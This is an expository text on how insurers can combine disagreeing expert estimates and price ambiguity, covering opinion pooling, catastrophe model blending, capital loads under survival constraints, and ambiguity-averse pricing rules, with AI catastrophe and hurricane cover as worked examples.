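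A small change in the experts' weights can raise the premium as much as a load does. Each percentage point of weight moved from the other three experts to the one with the highest estimate adds about $96,000 to the expected loss. Raising that expert's weight from 25% to a little over 32% increases the premium as much as a 25% load on the linear pool. An underwriter could therefore raise the price by adjusting the weights, without the increase appearing as a load. For this reason, the insurer should record the weights and the reasons for them separately from any charge for ambiguity.

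### What geometric pooling does better

The best argument for geometric pooling is that it gives the same answer whether the insurer pools the estimates before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose the experts learn of an accident that is ten times as likely in a year with a catastrophe as in a year without one. Each expert multiplies their odds by ten, and the probabilities become 52.6%, 9.2%, 1.0% and 0.1%, with a mean of 15.7%. But if the insurer averages the original estimates first, and then updates the 2.78% mean on the same evidence, the result is 22.2%. Geometric pooling gives 3.2% in either order.

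In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) consider this property compelling when all the experts have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. Without the property, someone could change the combined opinion by choosing when to release a piece of news. Their condition fits much of the debate about AI catastrophe, because forecasters mostly read the same public research.

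The discrepancy disappears if the insurer also updates the weights when the experts learn something. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, explain a formula by Howard Raiffa in which each expert's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that expert had given to the evidence. Suppose the accident has a 50% chance of happening in a catastrophe year and 5% otherwise. The expert who said 10% had given the accident the highest probability, so that expert's weight rises from 25% to 38%. The other weights fall to 22%, 20% and 20%. The weighted mean of the updated estimates is then 22.2%, the same as pooling first and then updating.

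Geometric pooling is also less sensitive than linear pooling to one high outlier. Dropping the 10% estimate cuts the geometric pool by a factor of about three, from 0.32% to 0.1%, and the linear pool by a factor of more than seven. But geometric pooling is just as sensitive to a low outlier as to a high one. If the lowest estimate were 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric pool would also fall to 0.1%, while the linear pool would barely change. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric pool zero, whatever the other estimates were.

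*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this sensitivity as a virtue, because using a geometric pool means taking experts seriously when they call something very unlikely. That is reasonable if the expert knows a fact that rules the event out, but less so for AI catastrophe, where few people could explain why they said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%.

A geometric pool depends on how finely the experts divide the possible outcomes, which is its most awkward feature for an insurer. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of two forecasters who agree on a 50% chance of a dry day but disagree about the chances of light and heavy rain. Pooling their forecasts over all three outcomes raises the chance of a dry day to 52%.

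The effect can be much larger for rare events. Suppose two experts agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2%. One puts 1.9% on an epidemic and 0.1% on loss of control, and the other reverses those figures. Pooling geometrically over epidemic, loss of control and no catastrophe gives a 0.88% chance of catastrophe, rather than the 2% both experts gave. A policy that lists the two causes separately would then cost less than half as much as one that covers any catastrophe, for the same cover. Linear pooling gives 2% for both policies.

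### Why no rule has every virtue

János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, proved around 1980 that when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pooling both leaves unanimous opinions unchanged and bases the combined probability of an event solely on the experts' probabilities for that event. Albert Madansky had shown in 1964 that, unless one expert has all the weight, linear pooling with fixed weights can give different results depending on whether the estimates are combined before or after they are updated on new evidence. An insurer therefore cannot have all three properties without relying on a single expert.

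Linear pooling can also make events correlated when every expert considers them unrelated. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance each to an AI-assisted epidemic and an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, and another gives 0.1% to each. Linear pooling with equal weights gives each disaster a probability of 5.05%. If they were unrelated, the chance of both would be 0.26%, but the pooled chance of both is 0.50%. Elkin and Pettigrew regard this as a serious defect, which geometric pooling shares. For an insurer it seems more like useful information. If one disaster happens, the pessimist is probably right, which makes the other more likely too. An insurer who covers both is therefore more exposed than it would be to two unrelated 5.05% risks.

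Linear pooling has an argument from accuracy in its favour. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, reports that for any other pool there is an alternative that every expert expects to be more accurate. This is a good reason for a group to accept linear pooling as a compromise, but an insurer cares more about how well the pooled estimate predicts actual claims than about how accurate the experts expect it to be.

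### Which rule forecasts better

Studies of real forecasts do not settle which method to use. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes a 1993 conclusion that simple averages do at least as well as more elaborate methods, but also argues that for yes-or-no events the linear pool is, on average, not extreme enough. Forecasters therefore often "extremize" their averages, pushing them towards 0% or 100%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) cites evidence that this improved forecasts of international events, but criticises the adjustments as ad hoc.

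An ordinary adjustment, multiplying the average logarithm of the four experts' odds by 1.5, would cut their geometric pool from 0.32% to 0.019%, about a seventeenth of its value. It might also move the estimate in the wrong direction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) argues that the adjustment should move away from the usual frequency of the event. Where it rains on 20% of days, for example, an average forecast of 30% should go up, although 0% is the nearer extreme. AI catastrophe has no usual frequency, so an insurer cannot tell whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

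Very little of this evidence concerns rare events, where the rules differ most. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, the linear pool is 55% and the geometric pool is 57%. Tammet and colleagues prove that for any two forecasts these pools fall on the same side of 50%, so both score the same in a contest that counts only correct yes-or-no predictions. For the four experts, the pools differ almost ninefold, but testing which is more accurate would require many comparable catastrophes. The case for linear pooling in pricing therefore depends much more on the arithmetic of expected loss than on any record of better forecasts.

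### Weighting experts by their record

Because the weights matter so much, the obvious approach is to give more weight to experts who have been right before. In the best-known method, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991, experts give ranges for quantities the analyst already knows. Experts get more weight if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as they claimed, and if their ranges are narrow.

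For AI, the test questions could be about next year's benchmark results, spending or minor accidents. These would expose people who are badly overconfident. But skill at predicting how fast AI systems will improve may not carry over to judging whether such a system would escape control, and there are no past catastrophes to test whether it does.

Scoring the experts on their catastrophe forecasts does little better. If the four experts had given the same yearly probabilities for the past four years, and no catastrophe had occurred, the weight on the 10% expert would fall from 25% to 18%, and the linear pool would fall from 2.78% to 2.11%. The other three experts would still have nearly equal weights. It would take about 70 years without a catastrophe for the 1% expert's weight to fall to half that of the 0.01% expert. An expert who gives 10% only for the coming year, because the systems are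 new, would lose no weight for the earlier years without a catastrophe.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, also barely separates the two experts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. After a year without the event, the 1% expert has a penalty of 0.0001 and the 0.01% expert has one of 0.00000001. Both are almost perfect scores on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, call the score "nearly useless" for comparing forecasts of very unlikely events.

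Even hurricane modellers struggle to decide how much weight to give each model. The standard database of hurricanes that hit the US Atlantic coast contains about 300 storms, a third of them major. Bradley (2024) concludes in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* that testing models against such a small record barely distinguishes between them. Roussos and colleagues add that companies use different scoring rules, which can rank the models differently. For AI catastrophe, the weights will be largely a matter of judgement, and an insurer should test how the premium changes with them.

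### Shared and separate evidence

Weighting all forecasters equally can overstate the importance of an estimate that some of them copied. Suppose two more forecasters join the four and adopt the 0.01% expert's figure after reading that expert's work. They add no new evidence about the danger, but the linear pool falls from 2.78% to 1.86%. If they had copied the 10% expert instead, it would have risen to 5.19%.

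The simplest correction is to group forecasters who rely on the same source, average within each group, and then average the groups. An insurer might count the Forecasting Research Institute's four AI models and its human panel as little more than one forecaster. A finer correction uses the correlation between forecasters' errors. If that correlation is r for every pair, n forecasters are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, four forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

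A single correlation figure may still leave out too much. Tammet and colleagues study chains of reasoning that share uncertain premises. They show that with three or more chains, comparing pairs is not enough, and one has to record which premises each chain uses. An insurer could likewise ask each expert which studies, forecasts and assumptions their estimate depends on.

Commercial catastrophe models also share sources. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2011) points out that using several models reduces some kinds of error, but not the error from the historical data they all use.

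Estimates from experts with separate evidence should be combined differently, because together they can justify a probability outside the range of the individual estimates. Suppose two experts started from the same probability, each made an independent discovery, and both now say 1%. Linear and geometric pooling both give 1%. The correct method multiplies their odds and divides once by the odds they started from. If they started at 0.1%, both discoveries raised the probability, and the combined estimate is 9.2%. It is only 0.09% if they started at 10%, since both discoveries then lowered the probability. Two safety teams that had each tested different parts of a developer's system might be in this position, and an insurer who received only their final figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

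### Blending whole loss models

A catastrophe model produces a curve of losses and their probabilities, and insurers combine curves from several models by blending them. In *Catastrophe Model Blending*, Calder, Couper and Lo (2013) distinguish two methods. Frequency blending averages the probabilities of exceeding each loss. If one model gives a 1% chance of losing more than $200 million and another gives 2%, the blend gives 1.5%. Severity blending averages the losses at each probability. If one model puts the loss expected once in 100 years at $200 million and the other puts it at $300 million, the blend puts it at $250 million.

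The two methods usually give different curves. Suppose an insurer covers a layer from $6 billion to $10 billion. One model gives a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss, and the other gives a 0.1% chance.

| | Frequency blending | Severity blending |
|---|---|---|
| Blended forecast | 0.55% chance of $10 billion | 0.1% chance of $10 billion, 0.9% chance of $5 billion |
| Expected loss before the layer applies | $55 million | $55 million |
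| Expected payment from the layer | $22 million | $4 million |

Severity blending has created a $5 billion loss that neither model predicts and that falls below the layer, so the resulting price is the same as the optimistic model's. Frequency blending applies linear pooling at every size of loss, so it gives the average of the two models' prices for the layer, which are $40 million and $4 million.

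According to seminar slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2015), averaging the models' expected yearly losses is consistent with both methods. But the methods can give different results for a layer, as the example shows, and for the capital an insurer needs to survive a rare loss. Dietz and Niehörster find that they also lead to different premiums for hurricane cover.

Calder and colleagues prefer frequency blending for totaling a company's catastrophe risks, but they defend severity blending as a way to limit mistakes. If one model estimates 100 and the other 200, an answer of 150 is unlikely to be very far off. This is sensible when experts all expect a loss but disagree about its size. It works badly for AI catastrophe, where the main disagreement is about whether the loss will happen at all.

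### Averaging models that contradict each other

Roussos and colleagues object to averaging models whose assumptions conflict. Their example is a set of 13 hurricane models from Risk Management Solutions. Some assume that the Atlantic alternates between busy and quiet periods and may turn quiet again. Others attribute the quiet 1970s and 1980s mainly to volcanic particles in the atmosphere, and so do not predict a return to calm. An average of the two matches neither theory. AI forecasts conflict similarly. Some assume that AI systems will soon automate their own development, while others assume slow progress with time to correct mistakes.

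An average can be the right way to calculate an expected loss even when the models conflict. If one of two incompatible theories is true and each has an even chance, the expected loss is halfway between their predictions, even though the true probability is not. The weights are more open to objection. The firm built most of its 13 models by combining a few optional features, so the number of models that support a theory depends partly on how many variants the modellers made. Weighting the models equally would give the most weight to the theory with the most variants. All of the models could also be wrong, and an average leaves out any possibility that nobody has modelled.

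Averaging also discards the spread of the estimates. The expected loss would be the same if the four experts all agreed on 2.78%, but their disagreement leaves an insurer much less sure how often it will have to pay. Roussos and colleagues think high-stakes decisions should reflect this difference, and propose choosing which models to consider according to how much confidence a decision requires. They conclude that averages are reliable only when uncertainty is small, data are plentiful and different scoring rules give similar results.

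Insurers told Roussos and colleagues that they shared some of these concerns. They often multiply the average probability by a number greater than one. Managers who are not close to the modelling usually choose the number, and the researchers found that these managers had no principled way to choose it.

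## Loading for the capital that disagreement ties up

An insurer can work out how much more capital it needs because the experts disagree, and charge customers what that capital costs. Unlike multiplying the average loss estimate by 1.25, which has no theory behind it, this method bases the load on a rule most insurers already have to obey, that they must be very unlikely to run out of money.

### The survival constraint

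A survival constraint requires an insurer to keep its chance of ruin in a year below a set level. The European Union's Solvency II regulations set that level at 0.5%. Insurers also have their own reasons to limit the risk. Kunreuther and colleagues cite research suggesting that bankruptcy is itself costly, and that managers fear for their careers if the company fails, a risk they cannot spread over many firms as shareholders can.

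Stone (1973) introduced the constraint into the theory of catastrophe pricing in *A Theory of Capacity and the Insurance of Catastrophe Risks (Part II)* and its companion article. Stone also described a stability constraint, which keeps an insurer's financial ratios within bounds. For example, Kunreuther and colleagues mention that US regulators might look more closely at an insurer whose premiums exceeded three times its surplus, the capital left after its debts.

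Rodney Kreps turned the survival constraint into a price in 1990. According to a published discussion of his article, *Reinsurer Risk Loads from Marginal Surplus Requirements by Rodney Kreps, May 1990* (1992), the central idea is to find the extra surplus that would leave the chance of ruin unchanged after the insurer adds a contract. The premium must then earn the return that managers want on that surplus, which gives the formula used for the dam policy:

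premium = expected loss + y × (Z′ − Z)

Here y is the yearly cost of capital, Z is the capital the insurer needs for its existing policies, and Z′ is the capital it needs after adding the new one. Under a 1-in-200 standard, Z is the smallest amount that the year's losses have at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding.

Because Z and Z′ describe the whole book of policies, the price depends heavily on what else the insurer covers. Suppose the insurer's yearly losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100 million, and losses on a new policy have a standard deviation of $10 million. If the new losses are unrelated to the old ones, the standard deviation of the whole book rises to only $100.5 million, and the insurer needs about $1.3 million of extra capital. If the new losses always rise and fall with the old ones, it needs about $25.8 million. At a 10% cost of capital, the capital load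 is $130,000 in the first case and $2.6 million in the second.

### How an unknown probability links policies

Disagreement about a probability can turn unrelated policies into related ones. Suppose an insurer covers N homes, each of which would lose L, and every home has the same unknown chance p of severe damage. Once p is fixed, damage to one home has no effect on the others. The variance of the total loss is then:

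variance = N × L² × E[p(1 − p)] + N² × L² × Var(p)

E[p(1 − p)] is the average of p(1 − p) over the possible values of p, and Var(p) is the variance of p. The first term comes from chance and the second from not knowing p. The second term is zero when everyone agrees on the probability.

For the 1,000 homes in the 2008 survey, one modelling firm put the yearly chance of damage at 0.5% and the other at 2%. If the insurer trusts the firms equally, it expects 12.5 claims a year, the same as for a known risk of 1.25%. For the known risk, the variance is 12.3 and the standard deviation is about 3.5 claims. When the firms disagree, the first term of the variance is still about 12.3, but the second adds 56.3, which raises the standard deviation to about 8.3 claims.

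| Homes | Expected claims | Standard deviation, known 1.25% | Standard deviation, 0.5% or 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| 100,000 | 1,250 | 35 | 751 |

When the risk is known, selling more policies makes total claims more predictable. The standard deviation falls from 28% of expected claims for 1,000 homes to 3% for 100,000. When the firms are split, it never falls below 60%, because the risk is either 0.5% for every home or 2% for every home, and selling more policies does not help the insurer find out which. The correlation between any two homes is less than half a percent, but over 1,000 homes it more than doubles the standard deviation.

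The extra variance requires extra capital. With a known risk of 1.25%, the insurer must be able to pay 22 claims to meet a 1-in-200 standard. When the firms disagree, it must be able to pay 31. If each claim costs $100,000 and capital costs 10% a year, the nine additional claims add $90,000 to the capital load, or $90 a home, which is 7% of the expected loss. This load comes from averaging the two firms' forecasts and meeting the 1-in-200 standard, so it applies even if the insurer has no dislike of ambiguity.

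The load is near the $67 a home in the survey's premiums under conflict that averaging could not explain. But this may be a coincidence. An unknown probability within a range would also link the policies, so it should also require a load, yet premiums under imprecision showed no such excess.

Larry Berger and Howard Kunreuther worked out in 1994 when this effect justifies a load, as Dietz and Niehörster recount. For a risk-averse insurer who maximises expected utility, ambiguity justifies a load if and only if it makes the policies in the portfolio more correlated. For an insurer who maximises expected profit under a survival constraint, they derived a load from an extreme case in which a loss has a 90% chance of being impossible and a 10% chance of being certain. An insurer with 100 such policies would expect ten claims, the same as if each policy had a known and independent 10% risk. But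 to meet a 1-in-200 standard, it would need to be able to pay all 100 claims, rather than the 18 it would need to cover if the risks were known and independent.

Berger and Kunreuther found that the survival constraint fitted the surveys of insurers better than expected utility did. But correlation between policies cannot explain a load on a single large risk, such as the warranty on machines that would all fail together. In the table, the standard deviation for one home is the same whether or not the firms agree.

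The same limit applies to AI. An insurer that covers 50 companies against accidents involving the same AI model has a book like the 1,000 homes, and disagreement about that model's risk should raise the capital the insurer needs. An insurer with a single AI catastrophe policy needs some other reason for a load, unless its cyber or liability policies would also pay out in the same disaster.

### Weighting the highest and lowest chance of ruin

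Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, supply such a reason by letting the insurer's attitude to ambiguity affect how much capital it holds. Each expert or model implies a different chance that losses will exceed the insurer's capital. In their rule, the insurer holds the smallest amount of capital for which:

α × (highest estimate of the chance of ruin) + (1 − α) × (lowest estimate) ≤ 0.5%

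The ambiguity attitude α ranges from 0, where the insurer trusts the most optimistic model completely, to 1, where it must meet the survival constraint even if the most pessimistic model is right. The general theory behind α covers choice under any kind of ambiguity, but Dietz and Walker apply it only to the chance of ruin.

For the 1,000 homes, an insurer with α = 1 would need to be able to pay 32 claims, compared with 12 at α = 0. At α = 0.5, the number is 31, the same as from averaging the two forecasts. Almost all of the load at α = 1 therefore comes from the link between the policies, and extreme aversion to ambiguity adds only one claim. At this level of capital, the chance of ruin is almost zero under the 0.5% forecast, so the 2% forecast contributes nearly all of the total chance even with only half the weight.

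The rule has two versions. The definition above averages chances of ruin. But when Dietz and Walker derive prices from the rule, they average the capital required under the most pessimistic and most optimistic models, and Dietz and Niehörster also describe the rule as an average of two losses. For the homes at α = 0.5, averaging the amounts gives 22 claims, halfway between 12 and 32, instead of 31. The known risk happens to require 22 as well, so the ambiguity load disappears. The two versions differ much as frequency and severity blending do.

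With the second version, the load has a simple formula when the models disagree only about the average loss and agree on how widely losses vary around it. Dietz and Walker first assume that the average is equally likely to lie anywhere between the lowest and highest estimates. Their result then simplifies to:

ambiguity load = y/(1 + y) × (2α − 1) × half the range of the expected-loss estimates

Suppose the estimates for the 1,000 homes run from $500,000 to $2 million. Half the range is $750,000, so at α = 1 and a 10% cost of capital the load is about $68,000, or 5% of the average expected loss. The load is zero at α = 0.5 and becomes a discount below that.

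Dietz and Walker also consider an insurer who thinks the middle of the range is more likely than the ends. The load, written in terms of the range, stays the same because the rule depends only on the two extremes, not on how plausible they are.

Under their own assumptions, the insurer's existing book cancels out of this formula, although they say that the load grows with that book's ambiguity. They assume that the models rank in the same order, from most to least pessimistic, for every policy, so the worst model for the old book is also the worst for the new policy. The range for the combined book is then the sum of the two ranges, and the new policy adds its own range however ambiguous the old book was.

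The existing book matters when the most pessimistic model for one policy is not the most pessimistic for another. Suppose one theory predicts that storms will mostly hit Florida and another predicts mostly Texas. An insurer that covers only Florida has a very ambiguous book. Adding Texas makes the total loss less dependent on which theory is right, so ambiguity could lower the new policy's price. Dietz and Walker acknowledge this kind of hedge but leave it out of their formulas. They think a single ranking of the models is reasonable for natural disasters and terrorism, where some models predict more of these events than others.

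### Why the expected loss stays the same

In this approach the expected loss is the average across the models, whatever the value of α. The insurer wants to maximise expected profit, which depends only on that average.

An insurer cannot make up for having too little capital under one model by having too much under another. If it relies on the optimistic model and the pessimistic one is right, it fails. Disagreement between the models can therefore change how much capital a cautious insurer holds without changing what it expects to pay.

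An older explanation puts the load in the expected loss instead. Dietz and Niehörster describe Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth's 1985 psychological model, in which people shift their estimates of rare events towards the higher probabilities. An insurer that did this would charge a load even if it cared only about expected profit. The model may describe how underwriters behave, but it attributes the load to distorted beliefs, so a customer would have good grounds to challenge the load.

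The size of the ambiguity load also depends on whether it is applied to the expected loss or to capital. A multiplier on the expected loss adds the same amount whether the policy is unrelated to the insurer's other business or adds to its largest exposure. The capital load is small in the first case and large in the second, so two insurers with the same α and the same experts can quote very different ambiguity loads for the same policy.

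For a single all-or-nothing policy, however, the survival constraint can make the required capital jump. Suppose an insurer's only policy pays $10 million if a dam fails, and the engineers agree on a 0.4% chance. The chance of ruin is below 0.5%, so the constraint requires no capital. Now suppose the engineers are split between 0.1% and 0.7%. The weighted chance of ruin passes 0.5% when α is above two thirds, and the insurer must then hold the full $10 million. At a 6% cost of capital, the load jumps from nothing to $600,000, on an expected loss of $40,000. A large book of other policies would smooth out the jump, but an insurer set up to cover a single catastrophe could face one nearly this abrupt.

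### Hurricane cover in Florida and Dominica

Dietz and Niehörster applied the rule to two sets of hurricane models. The first set covers wind damage to about 5 million homes in Florida. It combines storm frequencies from each of 15 models of hurricane activity, most of them based on global climate models, with the same simplified damage model. The second set covers 3,000 low-income homes in Dominica. It uses a single storm model, and the disagreement comes from six sets of assumptions about how well the houses were built.

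Both examples use a 1-in-200 standard and a 10% cost of capital. Each blended-model premium below is calculated by dividing the premium at α = 0.5 by the multiplier that Dietz and Niehörster say would raise the blended premium to that level.

| | Florida | Dominica |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $3.8 billion | $184,516 |
| Lowest and highest premium from a single model | $8.8 billion, $16.3 billion | $469,580, about $1.4 million |
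| Premium with frequency blending | about $9.8 billion | about $720,000 |
| Premium with severity blending | about $10.5 billion | about $860,000 |
| Premium at α = 0.5 | $11.3 billion | $934,322 |
| Premium at α = 1 | $13.6 billion | about $1.33 million |

For Florida at α = 0.5, the insurer holds roughly $75 billion of capital, and the capital load is $7.5 billion, about twice the expected loss. Raising α to 1 adds $23 billion of capital and increases the premium by 20%, to about three and a half times the expected loss. For Dominica, the premium is five times the expected loss at α = 0.5. Raising α to 1 increases it by 43%, because losses are much higher if the houses have no protection than under any of the other five assumptions.

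A stricter standard raises the price but doesn't necessarily increase the share of it that depends on α. When Dietz and Niehörster required the Florida insurer to survive a 1-in-500 loss, the premium at α = 1 rose to 4.5 times the expected loss but was only 16% above the premium at α = 0.5. The models' estimates happened to differ slightly less for the rarer loss.

Both blending methods gave lower premiums than the one at α = 0.5. Dietz and Niehörster infer that insurers who blend models may be showing little aversion to ambiguity, or even seeking it. To match the α = 0.5 premium in Dominica, an insurer using frequency blending would have to give the model with unprotected houses 69% of the weight, instead of the one sixth it gets under equal weighting. An insurer using severity blending would have to give it 28%.

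The inference about seeking ambiguity is weak because it assumes that α = 0.5 is neutral. Dietz and Niehörster note that this is only guaranteed when the models are spread symmetrically around a centre, and neither set is. One Florida model, based on sea surface temperatures, predicts much higher losses than the other 14, and the Dominica set has its own outlier. Setting α = 0.5 gives half the weight to an outlier, which is already pessimistic. An insurer that is indifferent to ambiguity and trusts the models equally would use frequency blending.

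If the frequency-blended premium is taken as the neutral price, the rule sets the Florida premium 15% above neutral at α = 0.5 and 38% above at α = 1. For Dominica, the premium is 30% and 85% above neutral. An insurer that reports its ambiguity load as the increase over the α = 0.5 premium would therefore leave out a substantial part of it.

### What the insurer still has to decide

Dietz and Niehörster price each portfolio as if the insurer had no other business, and they leave out deductibles and policy limits. An insurer with other policies would usually need less extra capital than these examples suggest. The results show how strongly α can affect a premium for hurricane cover, but not what an insurer should charge.

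There is also no way yet to measure an insurer's α. The surveys found loads for ambiguity, but their questions left out the insurer's capital, so nobody can calculate α from the answers. Dietz and Niehörster suggest that an insurer should calculate the premiums that different values imply and decide which it finds reasonable. They consider values above 0.5 and up to 1 plausible for an insurer that wants to be fairly averse to ambiguity. For Florida, the premium varies by $2.3 billion a year across that range. An insurer that picks α because it likes the resulting premium has not explained the premium, but it has made its judgement visible and can apply the same value to its next policy.

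Competition may limit an insurer's choice of α. Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*, simulated 50 years of trading among six insurers that used Dietz and Walker's rule. When all six had α = 1, they charged the most, held the most capital and failed least often. When each could choose an α of 0, 0.5 or 1 every year to maximise its profit, premiums were lower than when all six were fixed at 0.5, and more insurers failed than at α = 1. Small insurers generally chose lower values than large ones, and most of the severe catastrophes made the surviving insurers more cautious.

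The simulation is weaker evidence that a high α is wise. Bi and colleagues let the insurers' models differ from the true risk by a factor between 0.1 and 1, so the most pessimistic model was apparently accurate and all the others understated the risk. Insurers who relied on the worst case were therefore bound to do well. If the pessimistic model had exaggerated the risk tenfold, those insurers would have held capital they did not need and lost customers to cheaper rivals.

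Dietz and Walker leave open whether a company should follow their rule. Theorists usually defend such rules for a person or a social planner, and a company's shareholders may not share its managers' dislike of ambiguity. Many can spread their money over other investments, so they may care less than the managers do about one insurer's ruin.

The premium under this rule also depends on which models the insurer includes. Removing the outlier from the Florida set cuts the premium at α = 0.5 from $11.3 billion to $10.1 billion, while removing any model between the two extremes changes it very little. However, an insurer that bought only the most optimistic and most pessimistic models would considerably overstate Florida's expected loss, because the model with the lowest 1-in-200 loss has quite a high average loss.

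The true risk could also be worse than every model in the set. Dietz and Niehörster accept that an insurer who suspects this could reasonably apply an arbitrary multiplier to the calculated premium, though they would reserve it for dangers nobody has specified.

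## Loading by attitude to ambiguity, and deciding which estimates count

An insurer might charge extra for ambiguity even when a policy requires no extra capital, because it dislikes relying on a disputed probability. Take the dam policy again, which pays $10 million if the dam fails within the year. One engineer puts the chance at 0.5% and another at 1.5%, so the expected loss is $50,000 if the first is right and $150,000 if the second is. The insurer trusts them equally. Suppose it has no expenses, needs no extra capital and would charge $100,000 if both engineers agreed on 1%. Anything it charges above $100,000 when they disagree is an ambiguity load.

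### Three rules for the same contract

The most cautious rule is to price on the worst estimate. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rule its standard form in 1989. A decision maker considers a set of probabilities C, works out the expected utility of an option under each one, and judges the option by the lowest result. For an insurer whose policy pays L, the lowest expected profit comes from the highest probability, so:

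premium = L × (highest p in C)

The dam policy then costs $150,000.

Which estimate is worst depends on what the insurer sells. If it thinks that between 45% and 55% of the balls in Ellsberg's unknown urn are red, it would charge $55 for a promise to pay $100 if a red ball is drawn, and $55 for the same promise on the other colour. But it would charge $100 for the two promises together, rather than $110, because it would pay exactly $100 whichever colour was drawn. Gilboa and Schmeidler build this preference for hedging into their theory by assuming that a mixture of two equally attractive options is never worse than either.

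A less extreme rule, which goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, takes a weighted average of the worst and best estimates:

premium = L × [α × (highest p) + (1 − α) × (lowest p)]

With α = 0.75, the dam policy costs $125,000. Here α applies to the price rather than to the insurer's capital. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, show that, under their other assumptions, anyone who judges an option only by its best and worst expected results must give the two fixed weights, as this formula does.

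The third rule uses every estimate but gives bad results extra importance. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give each estimate a weight w, the chance that it is the right one. A function φ then converts the expected profit under each estimate into a score. The lowest acceptable premium makes the average score equal to the score for not selling the policy:

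w₁ × φ(premium − p₁L) + … + wₙ × φ(premium − pₙL) = φ(0)

If φ is a straight line, the premium is the ordinary average, $100,000. If φ bends so that a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps, the premium is higher. Klibanoff and colleagues derive an exponential curve for an insurer whose aversion to ambiguity is constant. It can be written as φ(x) = −e^(−x/k), where a smaller k means more aversion, and the premium is then:

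premium = k × ln(w₁e^(p₁L/k) + … + wₙe^(pₙL/k))

With k = $50,000, the dam policy costs about $121,700. The insurer expects to make $71,700 if the optimistic engineer is right and to lose $28,300 if the pessimistic one is, a combination it finds just acceptable. As k shrinks towards zero, the premium approaches the worst-case price of $150,000.

### Telling belief from attitude

Suppose the insurer now inspects the dam and decides that the pessimistic engineer has a 75% chance of being right. Its attitude to ambiguity is the same as before.

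| Rule | Premium, engineers equally credible | Premium, 75% weight on the pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | $100,000 | $125,000 |
| Worst estimate | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Mix, α = 0.75 | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Smooth, k = $50,000 | $121,700 | $137,800 |

A quote of $125,000 could come from an insurer with no aversion to ambiguity who believes the more pessimistic engineer, or from an ambiguity-averse insurer who trusts both engineers equally. Only the first insurer has a reason that a customer could answer with evidence about the dam.

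The worst-case and mixed premiums do not change after the inspection, because these rules do not use weights. The mixed premium can therefore be lower than the expected loss. If the insurer gave the pessimist 90% of the weight, the expected loss would be $140,000, but the mixed rule would still price the policy at $125,000.

In the smooth rule, the weights represent belief and φ represents attitude. Klibanoff and colleagues separate them by considering bets on which expert is right. The price an insurer would pay for such a bet depends on both the weight it gives that expert and its aversion to this kind of bet. If it would pay $75 for a bet worth $100 if the pessimistic engineer is right, it would not necessarily be giving that engineer 75% of the weight. One would need several bets to work out both the weight and the aversion. Nobody could settle such bets for an AI catastrophe, because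 a year with or without a disaster would not reveal which expert had the probability right.

### What one extreme expert does to the price

Now a third engineer says 10%, which implies an expected loss of $1 million. The table shows the premium if the insurer gives this engineer various weights and splits the rest equally between the first two. The last column is for an insurer with k = $500,000, who is much less averse to ambiguity.

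| Weight on the third engineer | Ordinary average | Worst estimate | Mix, α = 0.75 | Smooth, k = $50,000 | Smooth, k = $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not consulted | $100,000 | $150,000 | $125,000 | $121,700 | $102,500 |
| 0.1% | $100,900 | $1,000,000 | $762,500 | $654,600 | $105,000 |
| 1% | $109,000 | $1,000,000 | $762,500 | $769,700 | $127,000 |
| 10% | $190,000 | $1,000,000 | $762,500 | $884,900 | $305,900 |

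The third engineer's estimate alone determines the worst-case premium, even if the insurer thinks it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. Anyone who can add experts to the list can therefore raise the premium by adding one with a higher estimate.

The smooth rule does respond to the weight, but how much depends on the insurer's aversion. An expert with a 0.1% weight adds about $2,500 for the less averse insurer and more than half a million dollars for the more averse one. The more averse insurer did not look extreme when the engineers disagreed threefold, since its load was 22%, close to the loads in some experiments. But in the exponential formula a $1 million expected loss is 20 times k, and e²⁰ is nearly 500 million, so multiplying it by even a tiny weight leaves a very large number. An insurer should not choose k from its reaction to a small disagreement and then apply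 it to estimates of AI catastrophe that differ a thousandfold.

The load also grows as a percentage of the expected loss as the policy gets larger. With the original two engineers and k = $50,000, it is 2.5% for a $1 million policy, 22% for $10 million and 47% for $100 million. The worst-case load is 50% at every size.

### Why the evidence alone does not choose the set

All of these rules start from a set of estimates that somebody has already chosen. Bradley finds surprisingly little in the theoretical literature on how large the set should be, or even on whether its size should reflect the evidence or the decision maker's taste.

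An insurer could count every probability that the evidence permits. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, points out that this set is usually far too large. After a million draws from an urn, about half of them black, the evidence strictly excludes only an all-black urn and an all-white one. Four years without an AI catastrophe likewise exclude only a yearly probability of 100%. An insurer who priced on the worst remaining estimate would charge almost the full payout.

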